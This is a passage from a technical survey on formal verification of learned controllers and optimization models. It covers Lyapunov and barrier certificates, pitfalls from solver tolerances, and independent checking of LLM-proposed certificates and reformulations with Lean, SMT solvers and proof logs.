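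Verisig proved seven of the 12 controllers safe, didn't finish on four, and crashed on one. Each controller then drove the real car in a hallway 20 times, ten with most reflective surfaces covered and ten with nothing covered. A run counted as safe if the car didn't hit a wall.

| Controllers | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, ordinary hallway |
|---|---|---|
| seven with a proof | 64 of 70 | 47 of 70 |
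| five without a proof | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

The model assumed that every beam returns the distance to the nearest wall. On a reflective surface, a beam can bounce away, and the sensor reports open space. Covering the surfaces removed most of these faults, but the remaining crashes show that the proof's assumptions still didn't always hold. Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification correlates strongly with safe driving when the model is accurate. However, the controllers without a proof did almost as well in the covered hallway, so the test doesn't show that a proof identifies safer controllers.

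Two of the verified controllers caused most of the failures in the ordinary hallway. One completed none of its ten runs safely and the other completed two, while the remaining five controllers each completed nine. Verisig had to split the starting range into smaller pieces to verify those two than to verify the others. Ivanov and colleagues interpret this as a sign that a network may be more sensitive to its inputs. Difficulty in verifying a controller can therefore be a useful warning even when the proof succeeds.

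In simulation, removing five beams near the corner reproduced much of the unsafe behaviour, but Ivanov and colleagues couldn't train a controller that tolerated such faults. A follow-up study, *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023), learned a model of the sensor's noise from real scans and added a filter to remove it. Verisig then proved the car could take the corner safely with both the noise model and the filter included, so the guarantee covers the faults the noise model can produce.

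## Stability and safety certificates for learned controllers

A certificate can cover all future time, whereas computing the states a machine can reach proves only that it stays safe for a limited time. The certificate is a function of the machine's state that satisfies a few inequalities throughout a region, and a theorem then guarantees how every trajectory in that region behaves. The solver checks the inequalities without computing trajectories. Engineers often weaken the inequalities so that the solver can finish, but the theorem may then no longer apply.

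### Lyapunov and barrier functions

Suppose a controller should bring a machine to rest at the state x = 0. A Lyapunov function V works like stored energy. It is zero at the origin, positive everywhere else, and decreases along every trajectory. In continuous time, decreasing means that dV/dt is negative at every state except the origin. For a controller that acts in steps, it means that V is lower at the next state than at the current one. If V never increases, the origin is stable, meaning that a machine that starts close enough to it stays close. Strict decrease also makes the machine converge to the origin.

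The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the machine converges. For example, if dx/dt = −x + x³ and V = x², then dV/dt = −2x²(1 − x²), which is negative for every x between −1 and 1 except 0. The system returns to 0 from 0.9 but goes to infinity from 1.1, and its region of attraction is the interval between −1 and 1. In general, an engineer looks for a level c such that the set of states with V ≤ c is bounded and V decreases everywhere in it except at the equilibrium. A trajectory that starts in this set can't leave, because V would have to rise above c.

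A barrier function B proves that a machine never enters an unsafe set. B must be at least 0 at every starting state, negative at every unsafe state, and increasing over time whenever it equals 0. A trajectory could reach an unsafe state only by crossing from B ≥ 0 to B < 0, and the last condition prevents that. For a controller that acts in steps, the last condition is instead that whenever B is at least 0, it is still at least 0 at the next step.

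*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two state variables. The machine starts within 0.6 of the origin and must avoid a disc of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). A language model proposed a controller and the barrier B = 1 − x₁² − x₂². At the starting states, B is at least 0.64. The unsafe disc begins about 1.83 from the origin, where B is about −2.3. On the circle where B = 0, B increases at a rate of at least 0.3, so the machine never moves outside the circle.

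### Proposing and checking a function

A suitable V is hard to find by hand when the controller is a neural network, so programs usually learn V too, often together with the controller. The learner trains on sampled states and proposes a V. A verifier then searches the whole region for a state that violates a condition. If it finds one, the learner adds this counterexample to its training data and tries again. The loop ends when the verifier proves that no such state exists. The guarantee depends only on this last check, so a poor learner can slow the process but can't cause a false proof.

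A MILP verifier can encode V and the controller exactly if both are ReLU networks, but engineers have to approximate the machine's dynamics with linear pieces. SMT solvers accept more general formulas but handle them poorly when V, the controller and the dynamics are nested. Yang, Dai and colleagues instead use the bound-propagation verifier α,β-CROWN in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024). They construct V to be positive away from the origin for any weights, so they only have to check that it decreases. During training they search for counterexamples with gradient methods, which can miss some, and they run the verifier only after training.

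They also compared α,β-CROWN with a MILP verifier on networks trained with DITL, a method that Junlin Wu and colleagues published in 2023.

| System | State variables | MILP verifier (seconds) | α,β-CROWN (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| pendulum | 2 | 7.8 | 11.3 |
| path tracking | 2 | 13.3 | 11.7 |
| cart with a pole | 4 | 448 | 129 |
| planar aircraft | 6 | 1,935 | 217 |

While making this comparison, Yang and colleagues found an error in DITL's code for the aircraft. The code should have checked every state whose largest coordinate lies between 0.1 and 1 in absolute value. It used the smallest coordinate instead, so it skipped every state with any coordinate below 0.1, such as those in which the aircraft isn't rotating. The proof therefore didn't cover these states, which make up about 47% of the six-dimensional region. The corrected code couldn't complete training on this aircraft.

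Small networks can still take a long time to verify. The hardest case was a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane and receives only six lidar distance readings. Its controller and the network that estimates its position and speed have 16 hidden neurons each, but the proof took 8.9 hours. The verification competition includes similar problems in its cersyve benchmark, which contains learned safety certificates for control tasks.

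### Leaving out the origin

V and dV/dt are both zero at the origin, so the decrease near the origin is too small for many solvers to confirm. A common remedy is to exclude a small ball around the origin from the check.

Take dx/dt = 0.0001x − x³ with V = x². Then

dV/dt = 2x²(0.0001 − x²),

which is negative whenever |x| exceeds 0.01. If the engineer leaves out |x| ≤ 0.01, every check passes. Inside the ball, however, dV/dt is positive, so a machine that starts at x = 0.001 moves away from the origin and approaches 0.01. The origin is unstable, and no check outside the ball can reveal it.

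The remaining checks still prove that a machine starting further out ends up in or near the ball, though "near" can mean much further away than the ball's radius. Suppose V = x² + 100y² and the ball has a radius of 0.01. A trajectory can leave the ball at x = 0, y = 0.01, where V is 0.01. From then on V has to decrease, but the states with V below 0.01 form an ellipse that stretches to x = 0.1, ten times the radius. The engineer can claim that the machine reaches this ellipse and stays there, which may be close enough for its purpose, but not that the origin is stable.

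The excluded balls aren't always tiny. For one inverted pendulum that Cao and colleagues list, the original proof left out a ball of radius 0.4, which includes tilts of up to 23 degrees from upright.

### Numerical slack in SMT solvers

dReal, an SMT solver that handles sines and other nonlinear functions, allows a small slack δ in its comparisons. When an engineer asks it for a state that violates a condition, it answers either "unsatisfiable" or "satisfiable within the slack". The second answer means only that some state violates the condition or comes within δ of doing so.

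The function V = x² is a valid Lyapunov function for dx/dt = −x, with dV/dt = −2x². With δ = 0.001, however, the solver may treat any state with dV/dt ≥ −0.001 as a violation, and that includes every x within 0.022 of the origin. It can therefore return "satisfiable within the slack". It returns the same answer for the unstable system above, so this result doesn't distinguish a valid certificate from an invalid one.

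An "unsatisfiable" result proves that no violation exists, because this slack works like a true relaxation, unlike a MILP solver's tolerances. The slack can add states to the set of possible violations but never removes a real one.

The slack is also why engineers leave out the origin. Excluding |x| ≤ 0.03 is enough to get the answer "unsatisfiable" for the stable system, as is excluding |x| ≤ 0.15 for the unstable one. Both answers are correct, but neither covers the excluded states.

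### Taylor approximations

Some SMT solvers, such as Z3, can handle polynomials but not sines. Engineers who use them sometimes replace sin x with the first two terms of its Taylor series, x − x³/6. At x = 0.5, the error is below 0.0003. At x = 2.5, the sine is about 0.60 but the polynomial is about −0.10, so gravity in a pendulum model would pull in the wrong direction.

This replacement is an approximation without an error bound, so a proof or counterexample may not carry over to the real system. As with linearised dynamics, adding the error as a disturbance restores the guarantee. For |x| ≤ 1, the error is at most 1/120, or about 0.0083. If x is unbounded, the error is too, and this does not work.

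### Why a check on a box doesn't certify the box

Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN check conditions over regions with a simple description, usually a box. Even if V decreases at every state in the box, the machine may fail to converge from some of those states, because it can leave the box while V decreases.

Suppose that at each step x becomes 0.9x + 0.4y and y becomes 0.9y. Let V = x² + 9y², and let the box contain all states with x and y between −1 and 1. V decreases at every state in the box except the origin. However, from (1, 1) the machine moves to (1.3, 0.9), which is outside the box the verifier checked.

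Earlier methods therefore certify only the states where V is below its minimum on the edge of the box. In this example, that minimum is 1, and the ellipse V < 1 covers 26% of the box. If the controller acts in steps, this set may need another check, because a step can jump over the edge to a state outside the box where V is also low.

Yang and colleagues reformulate the problem so that the verifier can certify a larger set directly. They choose a level ρ and a rate κ and check that every state in the box meets at least one of two conditions:

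- V is at least ρ.
- The next state is also in the box, and V there is at most (1 − κ) times its current value.

The states in the box with V < ρ then belong to the region of attraction, because each step keeps the machine in the box and lowers V. In the example, with κ = 0.05, the largest ρ that works is about 1.56. The certified set now reaches the sides of the box and covers 37% of it.

The reformulation also makes training easier, because V no longer has to decrease at states with V ≥ ρ. For a quadrotor with six state variables, the gradient search kept finding counterexamples when V had to decrease throughout the box. With the new condition, training succeeded and the proof took 1.1 hours.

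### Sum-of-squares certificates

If V and the dynamics are polynomials, each condition says that some polynomial is never negative. One way to prove this is to write the polynomial as a sum of squares. In the box example, V decreases in one step by 0.19x² − 0.72xy + 1.55y², and

100·(0.19x² − 0.72xy + 1.55y²) = (4x − 9y)² + 3x² + 74y².

Anyone can confirm this by expanding the right side, which is clearly never negative.

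To find the squares, software chooses a list m of simple terms, here x and y, and searches for a symmetric matrix Q for which the polynomial equals mᵀQm. Q must also be positive semidefinite, meaning that vᵀQv is never negative for any vector v. Any such Q gives a way to write the polynomial as a sum of squares. The search is a semidefinite program, an extension of linear programming, and solvers carry it out in floating-point arithmetic.

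The method can miss valid certificates, because some polynomials are never negative but aren't sums of squares. Some stable polynomial systems have no polynomial Lyapunov function, as Liu and Fitzsimmons proved in 2026 for a system with two variables. So the machine may still be stable even if the solver reports that the problem is infeasible.

A report of success can also be wrong, because the solver lets the coefficients on the two sides differ slightly. Suppose the unstable system above had 0.000000001 in place of 0.0001. The polynomial that must never be negative is then

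−dV/dt = 2x⁴ − 0.000000002x².

The polynomial is negative for tiny values of x, so it isn't a sum of squares. But a solver with a tolerance of 0.00000001 can ignore the second term, return 2x⁴, and report success. The engineer would then wrongly conclude that the origin is stable.

An engineer can validate such a result by computing the smallest value of vᵀQv over all vectors of length 1. If this value is large enough compared with the errors in the coefficients, a small correction to Q gives an exact sum of squares. For the box example, the value is about 10, which leaves ample margin for the correction. For the matrix that gives 2x⁴, it is 0, so the certificate has no margin for error. The engineer can also round Q to fractions and check both properties in exact arithmetic.

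Few studies measure how often numerical certificates fail such checks. Cao and colleagues rechecked seven Lyapunov functions from SynNLF, a method that relies on a floating-point sum-of-squares solver, and only three passed under exact conditions. The other four may still be valid, since a failed recheck doesn't prove that a condition is false.

Gursoy and Mansard (2026) had better results with certificates for controllers in *Sparse Sum-of-Squares Layers for Certified Learning*. Their independent checker rebuilt the inequalities from the saved data and accepted all 18 certified cases and none of the 36 cases that were infeasible or close to the boundary. The test was small, so even if the 36 cases were a random sample, the true rate of false acceptances could be as high as 8%.

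Gursoy and Mansard also describe a solver that succeeded on the wrong problem. They compared software packages on certificates for chains of four to eight coupled oscillators. One package, SDPRLayers, is built for relaxations of quadratic problems and can't express this certificate, whose unknowns are polynomials, so they gave it the closest problem it could express. The package solved that problem at every chain length, but the result wasn't the certificate's margin and the relaxation was never tight, so they excluded the package from this comparison.

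### How many published certificates used weaker conditions

Cao and colleagues built DynaCertBench, a benchmark of 105 stability and safety problems, each stated with its exact conditions. They took 80 problems from the literature, made 11 by extending published systems, and designed 14 themselves. For the problems from the literature, the appendix lists the conditions from the original work.

| Problems from the literature | Number | Originally weakened | How |
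|---|---|---|---|
| stability and region of attraction | 29 | 21 | ball around the origin left out |
| safety | 45 | 4 | Taylor approximation |
| sets the machine never leaves | 6 | 0 | – |

Earlier work had therefore analysed at least 25 of the 80 problems (31%) only in weakened form. The number may be higher, because the list doesn't show whether a proof relied on numerical slack. For ten of the safety problems, the original benchmark reported no solution.

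Cao and colleagues also ran five existing methods on the problems each could handle, 51 in total. The methods solved 19 under their own conditions, but only 11 of those solutions passed under the exact conditions. Of the eight that did not pass, four were the SynNLF certificates, and for the other four the SMT solver returned "satisfiable within the slack". All four certificates from a method based on bound propagation passed.

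LLM2Cert uses a language model to propose a formula for the certificate and, if needed, the controller. The system first tests each proposal on sampled states. SMT solvers then try to prove most of the exact conditions. The remaining conditions, and any the solvers can't settle, go to Lean, a program that checks every step of a written proof. The language model writes the Lean proof but can't change the statement being proved, so it can't make the task easier by weakening a condition.

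In the barrier example at the start of this section, the SMT solvers proved three of the four conditions. The fourth, that B increases on the circle, contains a cosine. Z3 and Yices don't support cosines, dReal needs bounded variables, and cvc5 ran out of time. Lean accepted the language model's third attempt at a proof of this condition.

LLM2Cert verified 81 of the 105 problems. Cao and colleagues then ran each kind of verifier alone on the 81 finished certificates to see what it contributed.

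| Verifier | Polynomial systems (41) | Other systems (40) |
|---|---|---|
| SMT solvers alone | 41 | 18 |
| Lean alone | 30 | 34 |
| both | 41 | 40 |

The SMT solvers left 22 certificates unresolved, all for systems with sines, exponentials or other non-polynomial terms. Raising the time limit from 30 seconds to 15 minutes per condition increased the number of certificates they verified only from 58 to 59. Lean averaged almost ten minutes per verified certificate, compared with about four seconds for the SMT solvers.

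LLM2Cert timed out on most of the 24 problems it didn't solve, and a timeout doesn't show that a system is unstable or unsafe. The existing methods had solved two of the 24. LLM2Cert's certificates and controllers are short formulas, so its success rate doesn't carry over to neural network controllers like those of Yang and colleagues.

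## Checking reformulations and solver answers independently

LLM2Cert can let a language model write proofs because Lean rejects the faulty ones. Similarly, an unreliable program can rewrite or solve an optimisation model, as long as an independent program checks the result.

The rewritten model may not match the original, and the solver may give a wrong answer to the model it received. Either error alone can make the result wrong, so each needs its own check.

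### How often language models get the model wrong

Developers usually test an optimization model written by a language model by solving it and comparing the optimal value with a known one. *Automated Reformulation of Robust Optimization via Memory-Augmented Large Language Models* used this test on language models that had to turn requirements that must hold for every disturbance into a finite set of constraints. GPT-5.4 got 90.6% of 64 random problems right, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 87.5% and Qwen3.6-Plus 81.2%. On 32 problems designed around DeepSeek's typical mistakes, DeepSeek's accuracy fell to 70.8%. Giving it a short list of derivation rules drawn from earlier failures raised its accuracy to 97.4% on the random problems and 94.8% on the designed ones.

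Those problems are already written as mathematics. Results can be far worse when the model has to combine several requirements itself. The survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026) cites a test in which 91.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's programs gave the solver a feasible problem, but only 0.5% were correct.

Feedback from the solver mostly fixes code that crashes. In *PEARL* (2026), crashes caused 66.2% of a language model's failures before training with such feedback and 14.3% afterwards. The training helped, but most of the remaining failures came from code that runs and describes the wrong problem, which is harder to notice.

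### Why equal optimal values don't show equivalence

*SOVER* (Bhattacharyya and Baranwal, 2026) gives an example of two different models with the same optimum. A workshop has 100 hours of machine time, and each desk or bookshelf takes one hour to make. A desk earns $50 and a bookshelf earns $30, and the workshop can sell at most 70 bookshelves. The best plan is to make 100 desks, for a profit of $5,000. A model that leaves out the sales limit gives the same plan and profit, because the best plan contains no bookshelves.

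The error appears only when the data change.

| Data | Best profit with the limit | Best profit without it |
|---|---|---|
| bookshelf earns $30, limit 70 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| bookshelf earns $60, limit 70 | $5,700 | $6,000 |
| bookshelf earns $1,000, limit 0 | $5,000 | $100,000 |

*OptArgus* (2026) lists other errors that a test on one data set can miss. A model may turn "exactly two" into "at most two", drop a cost that happens to be zero, or allow fractions where the optimal solution is already in whole numbers. *ModelEquivBench* (2026) points out that two models can have the same optimal value but different optimal solutions. Equivalent models can also have different optimal values, for example if one states costs in cents and the other in dollars.

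*Fix What's Wrong, Keep What's Right* (2026) reports that inspection found 4 of 359 generated models (1.1%) that gave the right result on its benchmarks but didn't match the problem. That is a small share, but a company that reuses one of these models on new data every day will eventually get a wrong answer.

Changing a model's data can expose a missing constraint. The tool ReLoop changes a constraint's numbers and treats the constraint as missing if the optimal value stays the same. According to the survey, this raised the share of correct models from 22.6% to 31.1% for Claude Opus. But *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) explains that the test can raise false alarms. For example, lowering the bookshelf limit from 70 to 60 doesn't change the optimal value of the correct workshop model, so ReLoop would wrongly treat that limit as missing. The last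 row of the table is a better test, because a correct model's optimal value can't exceed $5,000 there. A model that passes may still contain other errors.

### Rewrites that fail on the next data set

A rewritten model can be correct for the data it was tested on and wrong for other data. Suppose the rewrite represents a whole number with two decimal digits. This works while the number stays below 100, but if next month's best plan needs 150 units, the rewritten model excludes that plan without warning.

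Robbins and colleagues built FLARE to check whether a reformulation is valid for every possible data set. They applied it to the cutting planes of EvoCut, which accepts a proposed constraint if the optimal value stays the same on a small set of test problems. Five of 43 proposed constraints were invalid. Three of these, including the one that forbids triangles, fail only for tours of two or three cities, which hardly matters in practice. The other two concern a tiling puzzle and are more serious.

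In the puzzle, every row and column of a square grid has exactly one hole, and rectangular tiles must cover the remaining cells. The goal is to use as few tiles as possible. One of EvoCut's constraints requires the cell to the left of any hole to be the bottom right corner of a tile. The table shows two ways to tile the same 3 × 3 grid, with one letter per tile.

| Row | Tiling that the constraint forbids | Tiling that it allows |
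|---|---|---|
| 1 | hole, B, C | hole, A, A |
| 2 | A, hole, C | B, hole, C |
| 3 | A, D, hole | D, D, hole |

In the forbidden tiling, tile A lies to the left of the hole in row 2 but continues into row 3. Both tilings use four tiles, the minimum, so comparing optimal values can't reveal that the forbidden one is missing. This doesn't matter to a user who needs only one best tiling of this grid, but a user who wants all of them gets an incomplete list. Tests on a few grids also don't show that a best tiling remains allowed on every larger grid.

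Robbins and colleagues also found a faulty reformulation in a collection of paired models for planning disaster relief. The slower model assigns each region to a single hub, but the faster one lets several hubs share a region. Suppose one hub serves a region for free but takes two days, another costs 1 and takes no time, and the average time may not exceed one day. The slower model has to use the second hub, at a cost of 1. The faster model splits the work evenly between the two, at a cost of 0.5. The faster model is a relaxation of the slower one, and its plan breaks the single-hub rule.

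### Proving a rewrite for all data

FLARE gives a language-model agent both models and a rule for converting the data of one into the data of the other. The agent translates all three into Lean. It must then write a map from solutions of the first model to solutions of the second, a map in the opposite direction, and a proof that both maps always work and preserve the order of the objective values. Finally, FLARE checks that the proof compiles, has no gaps and adds no new axioms.

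FLARE correctly classified all 54 pairs of models, 12 of which were invalid. A check that compares optimal values accepted seven of the invalid pairs and rejected two valid ones. EquivaMap, in which a language model proposes a map and the program tests it on one optimal solution, accepted five invalid pairs and rejected five valid ones.

A proof took almost seven minutes and cost $1.18 on average. When asked for a judgement without a proof, the same language model was also right on all 54 pairs and took 14 seconds. Such judgements are a useful first filter, but 12 invalid pairs are too few to establish a low error rate. A method that accepts a fifth of all invalid rewrites would have about a 7% chance of rejecting all 12.

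If FLARE finds no proof, the rewrite may still be valid. With DeepSeek V4 Pro as the agent, accuracy fell to 79.6% because the agent failed to prove some valid rewrites. A mistranslation would be more dangerous, since Lean would then certify a claim about the wrong models. A doctoral student in operations research read all 109 translations in the benchmark line by line and found no mistranslations. Robbins and colleagues suggest replacing the language model's translation with a fixed program that converts standard model files into Lean.

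### Searching for a difference

SOVER also starts with a language model, which proposes how the variables and data of two optimization models correspond. The SMT solver Z3 then looks for a solution that one model allows and the other forbids. In the workshop example, Z3 could return a plan with 80 bookshelves. If no such solution exists, Z3 looks for two solutions that the models rank differently. If it proves that neither search can succeed, the models have the same best solutions under the proposed correspondence.

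This test is stricter than the no-worse criterion from the first section. It requires both models to allow the same solutions, so it rejects rewrites that discard wasteful plans, such as the rewrite that merges two links of a delivery route.

Bhattacharyya and Baranwal report that SOVER classified 2,173 of 2,178 linear and mixed-integer pairs correctly. In 243 of these pairs, the second model lacked a constraint that didn't affect the optimum, as in the workshop. SOVER got 241 of them right, compared with 197 for EquivaMap. On an earlier version of FLARE's benchmark, SOVER got 111 of 116 right. Z3 took 0.03 seconds per pair on average, and the language model took most of the remaining seven seconds.

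For smooth nonlinear models, SOVER uses dReal and accepts only an "unsatisfiable" result as proof. That result guarantees that the best solution of either model is within a small tolerance of the best in the other. For models with lists of variables, SOVER fixes each list's length before checking, so a result for five warehouses doesn't cover six.

### Checking two model files

RPX, the checker that Bai and colleagues built around the no-worse criterion, takes the original model, the rewritten model and a certificate. The certificate contains formulas for converting solutions in both directions and a derivation for every claim about them. RPX determines the claims itself. They state that each converted solution satisfies every bound, constraint and whole-number requirement of the other model, and that its objective value is no worse than before conversion. An agent therefore can't get a rewrite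 accepted by leaving a constraint out of the certificate.

In the delivery example, the rewritten model assigns a cost of 3 to opening both links. The certificate has to show that any plan that delivers something costs at least 3 in the original model, where the cost is a + 2b. If q is at least 1, the constraint q ≤ 2a gives a ≥ 1/2, so a must be at least 1 because it is a whole number. The same argument gives b ≥ 1, so a + 2b is at least 3. RPX repeats these steps in exact fractions without solving either model.

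Larger rewrites need more complex conversions. If the new model allows fractional flows through a network and the original requires each link to be either fully used or unused, rounding each link separately could leave goods stranded at a junction. RPX has a built-in rule for this case, based on a theorem that a suitable whole-number flow exists at no greater cost. RPX only has to check that the theorem's conditions hold.

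Bai and colleagues tested RPX on the 240 models of a standard benchmark, MIPLIB 2017. An AI agent had 30 minutes to rewrite each model, and RPX certified all 240 pairs of original and rewritten models. The median check took 0.312 seconds, and the slowest took 57.8 seconds. In one case, the agent reduced the number of non-zero coefficients from 27.3 million to 138,331, and RPX checked the pair in 10.1 seconds.

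The 240 certified pairs show that RPX can express and check proofs for a wide range of rewrites. They don't show that the agent is always right, because Bai and colleagues prepared the certificates after selecting the rewritten models and didn't test whether an agent could produce both unaided. The reported times also leave out the time spent writing the certificates, the largest of which takes up more than a gigabyte.

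Bai and colleagues tested the RPX checker on 12,544 deliberately invalid certificates, and it rejected all of them. They also made 50,000 random changes to valid certificates. The checker accepted 429 of the resulting files, and separate checks confirmed that all 429 were still valid. These tests are good evidence that the checker is correct, but nobody has formally verified its 3,893 lines of code.

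| | FLARE | SOVER | RPX |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it compares | general models, before the data are filled in | models of one fixed size | two complete model files |
| Condition for acceptance | solutions convert both ways and costs keep their order | same solutions in the same order | solutions convert both ways at no greater cost |
| What the user must trust | translation into Lean, and Lean | proposed correspondence, parser and SMT solver | RPX and its reading of the files |

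FLARE suits a model that a company will reuse, and RPX suits one large problem that somebody needs to solve today.

### Solving without rounding

Even a correct reformulation can produce a wrong answer if the solver makes arithmetic errors. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (Hojny, Besançon and colleagues, 2025) describes an exact mode for the open-source solver SCIP that reads every coefficient as a fraction and allows no tolerances. A binary variable with the value 0.00001 no longer counts as 0, so such small errors can no longer loosen big-M constraints.

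Calculating everything in fractions would be too slow, so SCIP does much of the calculation in floating point and then makes the results safe against rounding errors. In the generator problem, multiplying the power requirement 4x + 3y ≥ 6 by 1.75 gives 7x + 5.25y ≥ 10.5. Since y isn't negative, the cost 7x + 6y is also at least 10.5.

Suppose rounding turns the multiplier into 1.7500001. The left side then contains 7.0000004x, which exceeds the 7x in the cost by 0.0000004x. If x is at most 100, the excess is at most 0.00004, and subtracting it leaves a valid bound of about 10.49996. If x has no upper limit, this correction fails, and SCIP may have to solve the linear program in exact fractions.

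Solutions need a similar repair. SCIP takes an approximate solution, rounds the whole-number variables, fixes them and solves for the other variables exactly.

Hojny and colleagues compared three versions of SCIP on MIPLIB 2017, running each problem three times with a two-hour limit. At least one version solved the problem in 350 of the runs, and all three solved it in 153.

| Version | Solved, of 350 runs | Average time on the 153 runs that all solved |
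|---|---|---|
| exact | 161 | 798 seconds |
| floating point, limited to the features of the exact version | 235 | 223 seconds |
| floating point, all features | 342 | 118 seconds |

Exact solving took about 3.6 times as long as the ordinary version with the same features. With all its features, the ordinary version was about 11 times as fast as the exact one over all 350 runs, because many of its techniques don't yet have an exact counterpart. If a similar factor applied to the digit classifier that Tjeng and colleagues verified in ten hours, an exact run would take four or five days.

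Ordinary solvers sometimes return inconsistent results. Hojny and colleagues excluded 1 of 1,047 linear runs and 36 of 845 nonlinear runs for this reason when they compared SCIP 10 with version 9. The linear rate is low, but it comes from well-known test problems, not from networks designed to provoke rounding errors, like those that led three solvers to wrong answers in the study by Zombori and colleagues. The exact mode doesn't yet handle nonlinear problems, where the inconsistencies were more common.

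### Proof logs for integer programs

Exact arithmetic doesn't rule out programming errors, so SCIP can also write a log of its reasoning in a format called VIPR. The log contains the problem, the best solution and the claimed bounds, followed by a derivation. Each step adds up earlier inequalities, rounds a bound to a whole number, or combines cases that cover all possibilities. Two generators of the small type cost 12, and the following steps prove that no plan is cheaper.

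| Step | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | y ≤ 0 | first case |
| 2 | x ≥ 1.5 | a quarter of the power requirement, with step 1 |
| 3 | x ≥ 2 | x is a whole number |
| 4 | 7x + 6y ≥ 14 | 7 times step 3, with y ≥ 0 |
| 5 | y ≥ 1 | second case |
| 6 | 7x + 6y ≥ 11.25 | 1.75 times the power requirement plus 0.75 times step 5 |
| 7 | 7x + 6y ≥ 12 | the cost is a whole number |
| 8 | 7x + 6y ≥ 12 | steps 4 and 7 cover every y |

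A checker only has to repeat the arithmetic in the solver's log. It doesn't need the solver's reasons for choosing particular cases or multipliers, and it catches any solver error that makes the derivation invalid. Hojny and colleagues report that writing and checking the log takes no longer than solving the problem. SCIP's developers provide one checker, and researchers have built another whose code has been formally proved correct.

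VIPR can't express the simplifications made in presolve, so the log proves optimality only for the simplified model. SCIP writes a second certificate to show that the final solution is feasible in the original model.

If a bug in presolve deleted the small generators, both checks would accept 14 as the optimum, because the log covers only the remaining model and two large generators supply enough power. This gap is worse in verification, because an INFEASIBLE result comes with no solution to check against the original model. For programs with only binary variables and whole-number data, a separate proof system can certify the presolve steps. For other programs, the engineer can avoid the gap by switching presolve off, but this may make the search much slower.

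Reading the model file can also introduce an error. If a network stores a weight as the single-precision number nearest to 0.1 and the export writes "0.1", an exact solver reads it as one tenth and proves a result about a slightly different network.

### Proofs that a network is safe

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, so only a "safe" verdict needs a further certificate, which a verifier can build much like a VIPR log. For example, suppose a network has one input t between −1 and 1, two neurons a = max(0, t) and c = max(0, t − 0.5), and the output a − 2c, and the verifier claims that the output stays below 0.6.

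The triangle relaxation of a gives an upper bound of 0.75 on the output, which is too loose to rule out 0.6, so the verifier splits on that neuron. If a is off, a = 0 and c ≥ 0, so the output is at most 0. If a is on, a = t. Adding c ≥ t − 0.5 and c ≥ 0 gives 2c ≥ t − 0.5, so the output is at most 0.5. The output therefore can't reach 0.6 in either case.

The proof records the split and, for each case, the multipliers that turn the constraints into a contradiction. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution, and Marabou can produce proofs based on it. The checker confirms that the cases cover both states of the neuron, that every constraint comes from the network or the property, and that the sums are right. No valid proof exists for a false property, so a correct checker could not have accepted any of the 29 false "safe" verdicts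 that the 2023 version of Marabou gave on SoundnessBench.

Most of the work comes from the number of cases. If a verifier has to split on 20 neurons in every branch, the proof has about a million cases. If each case has 1,000 constraints, the proof needs up to a billion multipliers.

A shorter proof can list only the neuron states in each case and leave the checker to show that the case is impossible. This format suits verifiers such as NeuralSAT, which Kaulen and colleagues describe as combining SAT solvers' search methods with a separate infeasibility test. But the checker has to solve a linear program for every case, and if it uses an ordinary floating-point solver, the engineer has to trust that solver again.

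Merging neurons can also shorten a proof, but the proof then has to show that the smaller network covers the original. In the earlier example with three neurons, the checker would confirm that each weight of the merged neuron is at least as large as the weights it replaces and that the inputs can't be negative. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* likewise splits the proof into one part for the small network and another showing that the result carries over to the original. An error in the merging program then can't lead to a false proof.

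Unless such a proof also accounts for rounding, it covers only the real-valued network.

### The model that no certificate covers

All these checks start from a model that someone has accepted as correct. FLARE, SOVER and RPX compare a second model with it, and a proof log shows that a solver's answer follows from it. If the site in the generator problem actually needs 7 units of power, not the 6 in the model, the eight-step proof is still valid, but the plan it certifies supplies only 6.

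No solver can compare a model with a description in ordinary language. *Autoformulation of Mathematical Optimization Models Using LLMs* (Astorga, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to rate how well each candidate matches the description, and an SMT solver only to remove duplicates among equivalent candidates. The rating can help find a good model, but it is a judgement, not a proof, so someone who knows the site still has to check the 6.
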